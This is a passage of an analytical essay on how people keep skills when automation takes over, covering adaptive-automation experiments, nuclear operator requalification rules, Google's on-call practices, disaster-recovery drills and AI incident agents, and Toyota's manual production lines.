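One explanation is that controlling a system teaches people what to look for when they watch it, which is how Kessel and Wickens explained the results of their joystick experiment. But ten minutes of manual work also changes what people expect. During that time they have to catch every fault themselves, which may remind them that faults are common. The control group had no interruption of any kind, so the experiment can't rule out that any break in the routine would have helped.

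There is some evidence that people's expectations of a computer affect how well they notice its misses. In the earlier experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues varied how reliable the computer was. For some participants it caught the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others it switched between these levels every ten minutes. People with the inconsistent computer soon noticed more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with a consistent one continued to notice a low share. Whether the consistent computer caught 87.5% or 56.25% of faults made no significant difference.

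The people with the inconsistent computer had not done the engine task by hand since their initial practice, yet they were at least as alert as the people in the later experiment who had just spent ten minutes doing it. Hands-on practice is therefore only one way to make supervisors pay attention. An employer who cares only about alertness could insert test faults at an uneven rate, which would be safer than making the machine less reliable. The case for manual work is stronger if it also preserves knowledge or skill, which the 1996 experiment did not test.

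### How often to hand the task back

The Navy programme also tried much more frequent handovers. Parasuraman and colleagues tested 24 people without pilot training in four 30-minute sessions. In each session, 18 of them spent ten minutes doing all three tasks manually, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten more doing all three manually. The other six were a control group and had no automation. The researchers wanted to know whether automating one task improved performance on the other two, and whether people did worse when they got the automated task back.

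Automating one task left people with less to do and helped them with the others. Tracking improved significantly and fault detection became faster, but the improvement in fuel management was too variable to be statistically reliable. The benefits were largest early on and mostly disappeared with practice. Participants were also supposed to monitor the automated task, and they reported about 40% of the small irregularities the researchers had planted in it.

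Performance after the return to manual control was on average 3.75% better than in the manual block before the automation came on. This is reassuring about the handover, but it is very weak evidence about skill decay. The participants had been away from the task for only ten minutes and were still learning it, so practice could have hidden a small loss.

In another experiment in Morrison's collection, the computer took over the tracking task for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times in a 20-minute session. In a preliminary analysis, people who switched more often performed worse. Participants did somewhat better when they controlled the switching themselves than when the computer did, even though the researchers had matched the number and timing of the switches.

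These results suggest that returning people briefly to the task every half hour or so works better than constant switching or long periods of pure supervision. But the best interval presumably depends on the task. Someone tracking a target can resume in seconds, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators needed much longer to understand what was going on.

### When to hand it back

Returning a task to manual control adds to a person's workload, so it can easily come at a bad time. Brian Hilburn and colleagues studied this timing with air traffic controllers who had a computer aid that worked out efficient descent paths for arriving aircraft. They measured mental effort through physiological signs such as pupil size, and found that workload was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time or only in light traffic. The controllers therefore did more of the work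 themselves in quiet periods without a heavier workload in busy ones.

Hilburn's team measured workload, so the result doesn't show that the controllers stayed more skilled. The team suggested that designers may have to give up some of the reduction in workload to keep people involved. In related simulations with tools for detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft, measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated that automation made the work easier, but the controllers rated it as harder. A system that relied on these measurements could therefore hand a task back to someone who already felt overloaded.

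Parasuraman's group later tested more directly when to hand tasks back, with 24 pilots in a one-hour simulation. The tracking task was hard for the first and last 20 minutes, like take-off and landing, and easy in between. One group got help with tracking in the hard periods and took over the engine task for ten minutes in the easy one. A second group took over the engine task in the hard periods and got help with tracking in the easy one. A control group got neither change.

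The pilots with the well-timed changes did better than both other groups on all three tasks and reported a lower workload. They also noticed more engine faults in the last 20 minutes, after the computer had taken the engine task back. But they were getting help with tracking then, which left them more attention for the engines, so the manual period doesn't explain all of the improvement. The pilots with the badly timed changes did no better than the control group, and slightly worse on some measures, so handing work back at the wrong moment apparently removed the benefit.

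### Confusion, consent and missed faults

Every handover creates a risk that neither the person nor the machine will do the task. In *Teaming With Technology*, a review of research on adaptive automation, Johnson (2025) warns that people may fail to take over from a system that changes in ways they don't anticipate, because they expect it to deal with the problem. The experiments that returned manual control to participants probably understate this risk, since the researchers typically warned them beforehand. A system that responds to people's pupils or heart rate would be harder to predict.

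Johnson recommends an obvious remedy, which is to display what the automation is doing and why. Vogl and colleagues found that this has a drawback. They had 24 Army aviators do several simulated flight tasks at once, with a system that could take over a task when a model estimated that their workload required it. In some sessions the display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and in others it didn't. The researchers also varied whether the automation took over by itself or only if the aviator agreed.

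The explanations increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the other systems. Asking for their consent helped them understand what was happening across handovers and rely on the automation more appropriately. The best combination was consent without explanations, and the worst was forced handovers with explanations. Vogl and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight. This seems a reasonable compromise with Johnson's advice, because an explanation that is useful in a quiet control room may distract a pilot who is doing four things at once.

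Consent is harder to reconcile with keeping people in practice. The aviators were agreeing to receive help, but a supervisor who must agree to take work back can refuse, and those most out of practice may be the most likely to refuse. Pilots can often already choose to fly manually, and many keep at least some of the automation on. One of the Navy experiments let some participants refuse a return to manual control, but a preliminary analysis found no clear difference between them and those who had to accept it.

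Performance triggers may also feel like a punishment. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when the system changed in response to their performance than when it responded to events or let them choose. Pilots who avoid hand-flying because they fear the monitoring software probably feel something similar.

The manual period also has a more direct drawback, because the person may be worse at the task than the machine. The simulator's figures allow a rough calculation of the effect. There were 16 engine faults every ten minutes, and the more reliable version of the computer caught 14 of them. A person who notices 35% of the other two leaves about 1.3 faults undetected every ten minutes. If ten minutes of manual work raises that rate to 62%, about 0.8 go undetected, which prevents roughly two misses over the next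 40 minutes. But people without pilot training caught only about three-quarters of the faults by hand, so they would miss about four during the manual period, 2.7 more than if the computer had stayed on. The exercise would therefore slightly increase the total number of missed faults.

With the less reliable computer, which caught nine of 16 faults, the same exercise would prevent about eight misses. This calculation combines results from different experiments and treats all faults as equally serious, so it is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that the more reliable the machine is, the harder it is to justify handing work back just to keep people alert. Far fewer faults would be missed during the exercise if the machine kept running in the background and handled those the person missed.

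### Assistance that steers people towards what they can learn

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar approach in driving. The system shares the controls with the driver and varies how much it helps, rather than switching between machine and person. It builds on blended shared autonomy, a standard method that mixes the person's steering and pedal inputs with those of an expert controller. In the driving experiments, the expert's inputs had a weight of 80%. Drivers who get this much help may do well without learning much, because they can't tell which results they caused themselves.

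Proximal State Nudging adds an estimate of how much a person could learn from each situation, such as a certain position and speed on a racetrack. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can manage with help but not yet alone. The researchers define the learnability of a situation s as

L(s) = expected score from s with assistance − expected score from s without it.

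Situations that are easy either way or hopeless either way get a low value. The system rescales the values to between 0 and 1, considers several possible paths, and picks the one with the best combination of learnability and task performance. In the general version of the method, it also reduces the expert's weight from α to α(1 − L), where L is the learnability. An expert weight of 80% would fall to 40% at a learnability of 0.5, so the person does more of the driving where there is most to learn.

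The researchers tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove a racing car around a two-mile track, and the other half practised parallel parking. Each half was split into three groups of ten, which practised with the new method, with ordinary blended assistance or with no help. The researchers compared everyone's unaided driving before and after the practice.

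On the racetrack, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with ordinary blending. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had over twice as many collisions while practising and ended up driving less smoothly and less like an expert than people who used the new method. In the parking task, the new method's clearest gains came when people had to park from an unfamiliar starting angle, where they improved more than seven times as much as the group with ordinary blending. They also had fewer collisions during practice than people who worked alone, though the group with ordinary blending had the fewest.

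Multiples like these can make a result look bigger than it is, because even a small improvement can be several times larger than that of a group that barely improved. It is also unclear why the method worked. The formula identifies where help affects the score most, which may not be where people learn most. The method is also designed to reduce help in those situations, so people may have learned more simply because they did more of the driving.

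Srivastava and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but their participants were learners who had little skill to lose. Participants practiced for two laps or four parking attempts in an experiment that lasted about an hour, and they were not tested later on what they remembered. The results are good evidence that assistance can be designed so that beginners still learn. An expert who uses the same assistance for years might keep their skill for similar reasons, but nobody has tested this.

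The researchers suggest extending the method to programming, where an AI assistant could vary whether it supplies a word, a line or a whole function. This would be gentler than turning the assistant off for a day, as some firms now do, but harder to build, because the system would need to score unfinished code and predict how well the programmer would do alone.

### From alertness to expertise

Johnson's review of 35 experiments published between 2000 and 2025 is the broadest recent look at how consistent the effects of adaptive automation are. On average, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and the handling of failures by about 0.30, and it reduced workload by about 0.50. The reduction in workload was the most consistent result, found in nearly all the studies that measured it. Only around half of the studies found that people did their main task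 better.

These averages need some caution. Johnson reports rounded figures and no statistic for how much the results varied between studies. The comparison groups include people with fixed automation and people with none, so part of the benefit may come from having any help. The review also combines results from systems that help people and systems that return work to them. Johnson found the largest effects for triggers based on the person's state, such as their workload, and the smallest and least consistent effects for triggers based on performance. But in the heart-rate experiment, a state-based trigger led to twice as many errors.

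In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also seemed to help operators recognise and recover from automation failures, although the research on this was limited.

None of the studies in Johnson's review measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two tested how well people could do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation, possibly because the system had handled the critical parts. These results give little support to the common claim that adaptive automation maintains skill.

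The experiments on returning work show that people pay more attention to a machine for a while after doing its job themselves, and this probably holds for trained pilots as well as students. But attention can recover in ten minutes because nothing has been forgotten. Someone who hasn't diagnosed a fault for two years may need to relearn how, and a ten-minute turn at the controls in which nothing unusual happens would give them no practice at it.

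The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study were good at noticing faults but had more trouble dealing with them, so making them more alert would not have helped much. To keep people able to diagnose faults, a system would have to hand back difficult cases as well as routine ones, preferably with the machine ready to step in.

Most of the triggers would be hard to use for people who set goals. A performance trigger would need a quick and reliable score for the quality of someone's goals, which rarely exists. Physiological signals can show that a manager is overworked, but not that they have lost touch with how the work is done. The remaining options are to hand work back after certain events, such as a run of complaints or a new product, or on a fixed schedule. A schedule doesn't identify who needs the practice, but it is predictable, takes little effort to run, and doesn't depend on people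 noticing that they are out of touch.

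## Compulsory shifts and simulator drills in nuclear plants and large computer services

To keep people in practice, US nuclear regulators require licensed staff to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and Google wants the engineers who look after its services to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. Ordinary shifts give people little experience of emergencies, so both add drills. These people are operators, though some also direct others or decide what to automate. Research on how fast skills fade has mostly measured how well people perform a task, not how well they choose goals.

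### What a nuclear licence requires

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses operators, who work a reactor's controls, and senior operators, who may also direct operators. Under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a licence holder must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep the licence active. The shifts count only if the holder fills a crew position that requires a licence, so a manager who only observes in the control room gets no credit.

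The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of full-time work. Full-time crew members easily exceed it, so the rule mainly affects licence holders who mostly do other work, such as training or management. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant and all required handover procedures, before returning to licensed work. This requirement fits Bainbridge's observation that operators need time to build a picture of what the plant is doing. At non-power reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter, and operators who fall short need six supervised hours to return.

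The rules also cover anyone a plant makes responsible for directing operators' licensed work. Shift supervisors therefore have to keep practising if they are to continue giving orders, which addresses one of Bainbridge's concerns. But executives who set a plant's budget or production targets don't need a licence unless they also direct this work, so the rules don't cover most of the people who set goals.

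Licence holders go through a requalification programme, which lasts up to 24 months and then starts again. They must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, in which they carry out a sample of their job's tasks. Supervisors or training staff also watch how they handle real or simulated emergencies. People who do badly in these evaluations can go into an accelerated programme, and the NRC can require more training before someone who fails the tests returns to duty.

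The regulations list 27 exercises, some only for certain reactor designs. Staff do 12 of them every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They do the other 15 every two years, including a main steam line break and control rods that won't move. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. If they rehearse an emergency at the real control panel, they discuss what they would do without moving the controls. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise, so a supervisor can complete the list without touching the controls. This makes sense for someone who directs a crew, but it is weak preparation for taking over from an operator.

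Instead of requiring a plant to follow the list, the NRC can approve a programme based on a "systems approach to training", which derives the training from an analysis of the job. Part 53, a newer set of rules, requires this approach and keeps the 24-month limit (eCFR). The NRC made simulators a formal part of requalification in 1987, when it introduced requirements for training and operating tests on them (Federal Register, 1994).

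### Why Google keeps its engineers on call

Google's site reliability engineers keep services such as Search and Gmail running. When the monitoring system raises an alert, the on-call engineer typically has five minutes to respond for services that users see directly and 30 for less urgent ones. Google limits on-call work to a quarter of an engineer's time, according to *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering. Engineers spend at least half their time on engineering projects, including automating their own work. They therefore choose some of what the machines will do as well as handling failures, so they are closer to goal-setters than pilots are.

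The chapter also warns about "operational underload", which happens when a system is too quiet or engineers are on call too rarely. Engineers who lose touch with a running service can become overconfident or underconfident, and they discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. Google therefore advises keeping teams small enough for everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter.

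Together these rules set a minimum and a maximum team size. With two people on call at a time, a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to keep each person's on-call time to 25%. If shifts last a week, there are 26 places to fill each quarter, so the team can have at most 26 engineers if everyone is to be on call once a quarter, or 13 if everyone is to be on call twice. Google offers no measurements to support the choice of once or twice a quarter, so it is best read as the judgment of experienced people.

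On-call shifts also help engineers keep up with changes to a system. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, the book's chapter on training, points out that colleagues may rebuild part of a system while an engineer is busy with something else. The engineer's knowledge would then be out of date even if they had forgotten nothing. In one exercise, a new recruit works out how a service fits together, draws a diagram and presents it to a senior colleague, who often discovers that their own understanding is outdated. Similarly, a director who once did the job well may remember it accurately but be wrong about how people do it today.

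But an engineer can be on call without having anything to fix. Google says that a typical day on call should have no incidents. Someone who is on call for one quiet week a quarter could go many months without diagnosing a serious failure. A nuclear operator can also complete the required shifts while the reactor runs steadily. Such shifts keep people familiar with the current system and its routines but give them little practice at handling emergencies.

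### Role-played incidents and staged outages

Google's least resource-intensive drill is a role-playing game called the "Wheel of Misfortune", which some teams play every week. One engineer prepares a scenario based on a past or invented outage. Two colleagues play the people on call, and the rest of the team watches. The engineer announces an alert, asks the players what they would check or do, and tells them what they would see as a result. The players have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* suggests re-creating past incidents.

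The game lets players practise diagnosis, which gave the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study a lot of trouble. However, the organiser invents the system's responses, so if the organiser misunderstands the system, everyone in the room may learn the same mistake. Google therefore also has engineers break real systems, preferably ones it has temporarily cut off from users and loaded with artificial traffic.

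The Search team runs a quarterly exercise called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Participants gradually damage a group of servers and discuss which measurements might change. They explain their predictions, then compare them with the results. The exercise tests process knowledge well because people can't rely on a memorised response. It also uncovers bugs, since the servers don't always withstand damage as well as the engineers expect.

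Google's largest drill is Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), which began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes it as an annual event lasting several days, in which organisers break live systems and bar key experts and leaders from helping. This tests whether the company can recover without them.

In one exercise, the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by shutting down a data centre and disconnecting the headquarters campus, which an earthquake there would also affect. This cut off the services that some teams had moved to their own workstations to keep them running. The outage also broke the systems that check people's identity, which locked most teams out of their computers. Offices elsewhere had to take over the on-call work, but the system for redirecting alerts to them depended on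 something the outage had affected. An approvals system kept running, but it was useless because everyone who could approve anything was at headquarters.

Other problems had little to do with computers. In the first drill that used the emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found the plan, but the line could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre had to buy diesel for the generators without their usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they found an employee willing to put a six-digit bill on a personal credit card.

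These discoveries are mostly about the organisation, not any one engineer's skill, so they may be more useful to goal-setters than a test of technical skill. A director who approved the emergency plan would learn that almost nobody could find it. But DiRT deliberately keeps leaders out of the response, so leaders would learn this from the results and not from doing the work.

### How fast skills fade

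Researchers usually express skill decay in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores normally vary. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles. People tested less than a day after training had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations), but those who had gone more than a year without practice had lost 1.40. If scores follow a bell curve, that loss would put an average person below about 92% of newly trained people.

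Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and larger losses in accuracy (1.02) than in speed (0.33). If this holds in a control room, people who are out of practice may still act quickly but make more mistakes. That could easily mislead a manager who judges readiness by response speed.

The figure for losses after a year is less reliable than it looks, because only 2% of the results, or roughly four, came from tests more than a year after training. About half came from tests within a week, and most of the tasks were artificial laboratory exercises. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research more relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38. Losses after more than a day ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the break.

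*Procedural skill retention and decay* has much more data on long breaks, though only for skills with a physical component. It estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lose half their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy, about 13 months for speed, and about 11 months for tasks that combine the two.

Skills vary widely around these averages. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reviews research on when health workers lose particular skills. Skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation declined four to six months after training, in keyhole surgery after six to eight months, and in inserting dialysis catheters only after a year. The findings were inconsistent even for similar skills, and most of the studies tested novices or recent graduates.

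*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports slower losses than the averages suggest. A year after training, participants had kept an estimated 76% of their improvement in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their improvement in rated quality, though the estimates for errors and quality were very uncertain. Most of the extra errors came from dropping the needle or thread, while unnecessary punctures barely increased, so a single score can hide which parts of a task people have forgotten.

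### How often people need to practise

The research modestly supports quarterly practice. If accuracy declines steadily and people lose half their gains in six and a half months, they lose a little under a quarter in three months. That loss seems tolerable between spells of routine work, especially for experienced staff who use related skills in the meantime.

The longer gaps in the nuclear list are more worrying. At the same rate, people would lose almost all their gains in accuracy in 13 months, well before an exercise held every two years was repeated. This calculation probably overstates the loss for nuclear crews, because they are not novices, their exercises overlap, and their plants may train them more often than the rules require. *Procedural skill retention and decay* also found signs that occasional chances to use a skill slow its decline. But diagnosing a reactor fault is largely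 a thinking task, so that ability may fade faster than these figures suggest.

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. As with hand-flying, this helps little in an emergency, when the first attempt may be the only one. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that studies need to separate what people retained from what they relearned during the test. If researchers average several attempts after a break, they may underestimate how badly people do on the first.

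A sensible schedule would therefore depend on how fast each skill fades, how often people use it in ordinary work and how much time they would have to recover it. The nuclear list reflects these factors only roughly, through its annual and two-yearly groups. Google's minimum applies to whole shifts, so it is the same for an engineer who has just handled three difficult outages as for one who has handled none.

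### Whether drills help in real emergencies

A drill is useful only if what people learn transfers to real events, and the evidence for that transfer is much weaker than the evidence that skills fade. Nuclear staff can take their operating tests on simulators, so a good result shows that they can handle the simulator, but not necessarily a real event. At Google, the number of people who found the emergency plan rose from one to more than 100, which is encouraging, but Google measured this in another drill. The Michigan pipeline controllers had trained on simulators and still failed to recognise a real rupture.

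Google's own training chapter acknowledges that engineers will always learn more from real outages than hypothetical ones. It recommends that new engineers first "shadow" colleagues, receiving copies of real alerts without being responsible for them. In some teams, they then take charge while an experienced colleague diagnoses the problem separately and stays ready to help. An engineer writing for Google Cloud describes preparing for a first shift with weekly role-playing, shadowing and a period as the second person on call. This combination may work well, but such an account can't show how much the role-playing contributed.

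The main weakness of drills, as Bainbridge noted of simulators, is that somebody has to think of the failure beforehand. How much this matters depends on what determines the consequences of a failure, as the table shows.

| Type of drill | What determines how the system responds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played incident | The organiser's knowledge | The organiser may misunderstand the system |
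| Plant simulator | A model of the plant | The model may omit faults its designers didn't foresee |
| Failure on a separate copy | Real software under artificial load | The copy may differ from the live system |
| Outage on live systems | The real system and the people who use it | Organisers have to avoid doing too much harm |

Google's organisers chose the earthquake but didn't have to predict everything that followed, so breaking a live system can reveal consequences that nobody imagined. A simulator is less likely to do this, because its designers must have included the relevant connections in the model. Nuclear plants can't use Google's method, since no one would deliberately cause a loss of coolant in a working reactor.

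Even live tests don't prepare staff for every outage. Google exempts services that it already knows would fail, which is sensible but means that staff don't practise rescuing them. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses major outages in which no single component failed. Switching components off in a drill is unlikely to prepare people for outages of this kind. Commercial tools for staging failures, such as the one Owen (2026) announced for Google's cloud customers in *Simplify your resilience testing strategy with Fault Injection Testing*, make it easier to rehearse known faults but don't solve this problem.

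Bainbridge proposed teaching general problem-solving strategies, and one of Google's classes comes close to this. The students imagine that everyone who runs Google News has disappeared on a cruise and that they must take over the service. They trace a request through Google's systems to learn how the service works. Halfway through, the instructors ask them to find another route into the system, which shows them that their first assumption was too narrow. The exercise teaches people how to investigate an unfamiliar system, but Google doesn't report whether they handle real outages better afterwards.

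Google could test whether extra drills help engineers deal with real incidents. It could assign the drills to some teams at random, then compare how teams with and without them deal with incidents over the following year. The company already runs randomised tests of its incident tools. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* that giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about an incident's cause cut the average time to bring it under control by 10%. Serious incidents are rare, so the test of drills would need many teams, but few organisations are better placed to run it.

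### What the practice costs

Routine shifts provide practice with little extra staff time when someone has to do the work anyway. A nuclear manager with another job spends about a ninth of a full-time quarter on the minimum shifts, but fills a place on the crew during that time. A manager whose licence lapses has to do 40 hours of supervised work, which also takes some of the supervising operator's attention.

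The regulations don't set a number of hours for requalification, so the share of crew time it takes depends on each plant's programme. Lectures, examinations and simulator sessions take staff away from the control room, so the plant needs enough licensed people to cover for them. Plants can't easily share a simulator, because it must behave like the particular plant and have a similar arrangement of controls. A small plant with few licensed staff would therefore pay more per person for its simulator than a large plant with the same equipment.

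Google pays for on-call time outside normal working hours. Great Circle (2018) reported that engineers received 33% of their normal pay rate for these hours if they had to respond within 30 minutes, and 66% if they had to respond within five. To prevent burnout, the extra pay was capped at 15% of base salary unless a vice-president approved more. Google would have to pay most of this anyway to keep services running around the clock. The cost of practice is the extra amount it pays to give people shifts that it could have assigned to someone else, which is probably small.

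Staged outages cost much more. DiRT takes several days of work by hundreds of engineers and operations staff, and it has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Organisers reduce the danger by preparing a way to reverse each test and running a command centre where experts can step in. Training on real systems is also hard to extend to everyone. Slides from a USENIX (2024) conference talk describe a week-long course in which new reliability engineers can break a simple photo service that runs on Google's real systems. The course is expensive and infrequent, and Google has at least ten times as many other engineers as reliability engineers.

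### When AI handles the routine incidents

On-call shifts provide practice with little extra effort only while there are incidents for people to handle. Google has built an agent called AI Operator that is the first to respond to alerts, investigates them and chooses a remedy. It has run on thousands of incidents. It fixes minor ones by itself, requests an engineer's approval for critical operations, and hands over to a person if it can't find the cause.

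InfoQ (2026) reports a concern that engineers will get less practice as AI handles the simple failures, while the incidents left for them become harder. Great Circle (2026) adds that an engineer who no longer troubleshoots a service may be relying on a six-month-old understanding of it. Both are practitioners' arguments rather than measurements, but they follow closely from what Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants.

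Papapanagiotou and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when those skills can't keep up with the scale of the work. Google expects AI to increase the volume of code changes about fourfold, and they want engineers to move from responding to incidents to designing safety limits and supervising agents. Their argument has some force, because if an agent can safely fix a common fault in seconds, it is hard to defend making users wait while an engineer practises on it.

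But their plans still depend on people who can diagnose failures. Engineers approve the agent's critical actions and take over the cases it can't solve. Google also tests whether its agents are ready for more independence using examples of correct responses to past incidents, and engineers check those examples. If engineers can no longer recognise a correct response, those tests become less reliable too.

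The system also includes a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause all the agents during a catastrophic outage. Engineers could then have to handle the worst failures themselves after months in which agents handled most of the others. Malesevic and Heiser say in *AI in SRE*, a post introducing the longer paper, that AI systems need automated or manual backups and that continuity plans must cover AI failures. A manual backup works only if people can still do the job. Google could test whether they can by adding an outage to DiRT in which engineers have to recover a service with the agents switched off.

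## Toyota: going to see the work, and keeping some lines manual

Pilots, reactor operators and Google's engineers practise mainly so that they can take over when something fails. Toyota wants even people who will never take over to stay in contact with the work. Its managers, who set goals, are supposed to go to where a problem arose before they decide what to do about it. Toyota has also switched off machines on some of its Japanese lines and had workers make the parts by hand, so that the workers can design better machines. These workers are closer to operators, though they also set goals when they decide how a machine should do a job.

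Most of the evidence comes from Toyota itself or from visitors to its plants. The published figures measure waste, defects and the length of production lines, not workers' skill or managers' judgment.

### Go and see as a way of deciding

Toyota calls the rule genchi genbutsu, or "go and see", and the place where work happens the genba. Mitsuru Kawai, then an executive vice president, presented the company's definition in *Monozukuri Supporting Toyota's Competitiveness* (2018; "monozukuri" means making things). It requires people to go to the source and check the facts themselves to find the true cause, then quickly agree, decide and act, so a manager who tours a plant without deciding anything does not fully follow it.

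Managers on these visits look for waste and for abnormalities, such as a faulty part or a delay. Abnormalities are hard to miss on a production line. Toyota says that its machines stop automatically when they detect one, that workers can pull a cord to stop the line, and that a board lights up to call for help.

Waste is harder to see, and Toyota has trained people to find it by letting them struggle. Jeffrey Liker, a University of Michigan professor who has written several books on Toyota, described the training to Bloomberg in a 2014 article carried by the NZ Herald. Newcomers to an internal consulting division got three months to finish a project, for example at a supplier's loading docks. Their boss could have done it in three weeks and the next manager up in about three days, but neither would give them the answer. Akio Toyoda, later Toyota's president and now its chairman, went through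 this training.

A more famous story is about Taiichi Ohno, the executive who founded that division and codified Toyota's production methods. He is said to have drawn a chalk circle on a factory floor and made a manager stand in it for hours until the manager saw what was wrong, though the story may be apocryphal. The loading-dock projects are better documented and required people to do far more than stand and watch. If Toyota's executives do learn a lot from short visits, that may be partly because they had months of this training. A company that copies only the visits may learn much less.

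In a lecture published as Toyota Times' *Chairman Toyoda on TPS and his Fight to Restore Authority* (2024), Toyoda lists some of his most painful decisions as president, including pulling out of Formula One, ending production in Australia and closing a plant in Japan. He says that each time he pictured the effect on the workplace and the people who would suffer, based on what he had seen and heard there. He believes this lets a leader take full responsibility for a decision. That may be true, but it mostly concerns how he decided rather than what he decided. A leader could visit a plant, understand exactly what closing it would do, and still be wrong to close it.

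Smaller cases show more clearly how a visit can change a goal. *Toyota Puts People at the Center of the Future of Monozukuri* (Toyota Times, 2026) describes a Toyota project to improve factory work, part of which Kyoko Takiue manages. Past improvements to the lines had mostly aimed to raise productivity. When Takiue visited plants and asked people what they wanted, many said there weren't enough restrooms, and the project began to renovate and expand them.

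A questionnaire might have revealed the same thing. The head of the project learned from one 19-year-old worker's letter how exhausted that worker was. Visits probably help most when managers don't yet know what to ask, or when people have stopped expecting anyone to respond.

### Making parts by hand to improve the machine

Kawai started in Toyota's forging shop as a teenager and rose to the top of the company without a university degree. According to The Japan Times (2018), even as a vice president he went to the forging plant each day instead of his office and taught younger workers what he knew.

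He first became worried about lost skills when he saw Toyota's engineers at work in developing countries. Plants there still relied on manual work, and engineers from Japan who had lost their manual skills could only give spoken advice, "like a pundit", he says in Toyota UK's *TNGA explained*. They were in the same position as Bainbridge's supervisor, who has stopped practising and can't help when called.

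Toyoda asked Kawai to spread craft skills through the company's Japanese plants. According to Bloomberg's article, by 2014 Toyota had introduced about 100 workspaces over three years that used a lot of manual work. These workspaces were a small part of production. At Toyota's Motomachi plant, 760 robots took part in 96% of the production process.

The method reverses the usual order of automation. Workers first do the job entirely by hand, removing wasted effort, unevenness and unreasonable demands until anyone can do it safely and correctly. Engineers then build a machine, which should be simple, compact, cheap and able to detect when something is wrong. Workers keep looking for improvements, and engineers build those into the next version.

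In one of Kawai's examples, robots welded the underside of the Land Cruiser. He noticed that the weld seams were too wide and had some defects, so he stopped the robots and had people weld by hand. Bork reports in *On being human* that the workers could see whether a groove was one millimetre or half a millimetre wide, and they adjusted the weld to fit. Kawai then had them program the robots themselves. By his account, the plant used 10% less welding wire, and one person could handle quality control where three had been re-welding seams.

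Manual experience can also help someone find a cheaper design. Miller's *More Gems from Gemba-focused Executive VP Kawai* summarises an interview in which Kawai discusses fitting a 9-millimetre shaft into a 10-millimetre hole. Engineers would design a robot to centre the shaft, which leaves a margin of half a millimetre on each side. A worker suggested pushing the shaft to one side, which leaves a full millimetre on the other. Kawai put the difference in cost and complexity at roughly tenfold.

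In his 2018 presentation, Kawai demonstrated that a robot taught by someone who had studied calligraphy wrote better characters than one taught by someone who hadn't. He concluded that a machine can do skilled work only if someone skilled teaches it. In another of his examples, engineers copied how a craftsman moved a spray gun, which reduced how much a painting robot had to turn at the edges of a part.

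These are good reasons to have skilled people around when a company designs a machine, but weaker ones for everyone to keep practising, since a firm could keep a few experts and record what they do. Kawai answers that the learning never ends, because machines only repeat what people have taught them and someone has to keep improving the machines. He brought an old manual line from Toyota's plant in Brazil to Honsha, the company's original plant in Toyota City, where it made part of a van's transmission. Toyota UK reports that the line was 50% less efficient than a fully automated one, but Kawai considered it vital for training engineers.

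### What the results at Honsha can show

The best-known results come from the forging area at Honsha, which Kawai supervised directly. Workers there hammered metal into crankshafts by hand and used what they learned to improve production. Bloomberg's article reports that by 2014 Toyota had eliminated about 10% of the material-related waste in making crankshafts and had shortened the production line by 96% in three years.

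Toyota supplied both figures, and there was no comparison group. The figures come from one of Toyota's approximately 100 manual workspaces, so the company may have publicised its best results.

The 96% reduction in length needs particular care because it would shrink a 50-metre line to two metres, which is hard to achieve by trimming waste from the same equipment. Toyota may have replaced the line with something different, and the change in length would then be weak evidence of what the workers learned. Liker reports smaller changes at the same plant. He says in Gray's *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota*, an article for a construction firm, that workers halved the floor area of the line from Brazil.

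Honsha also had other reasons to improve. Toyota lost money in the recession after 2008, partly because its highly automated lines were expensive to keep when demand fell. According to Liker, Toyota then set out to simplify its automation and make its lines shorter and more flexible. It might therefore have shortened the lines even without any manual practice.

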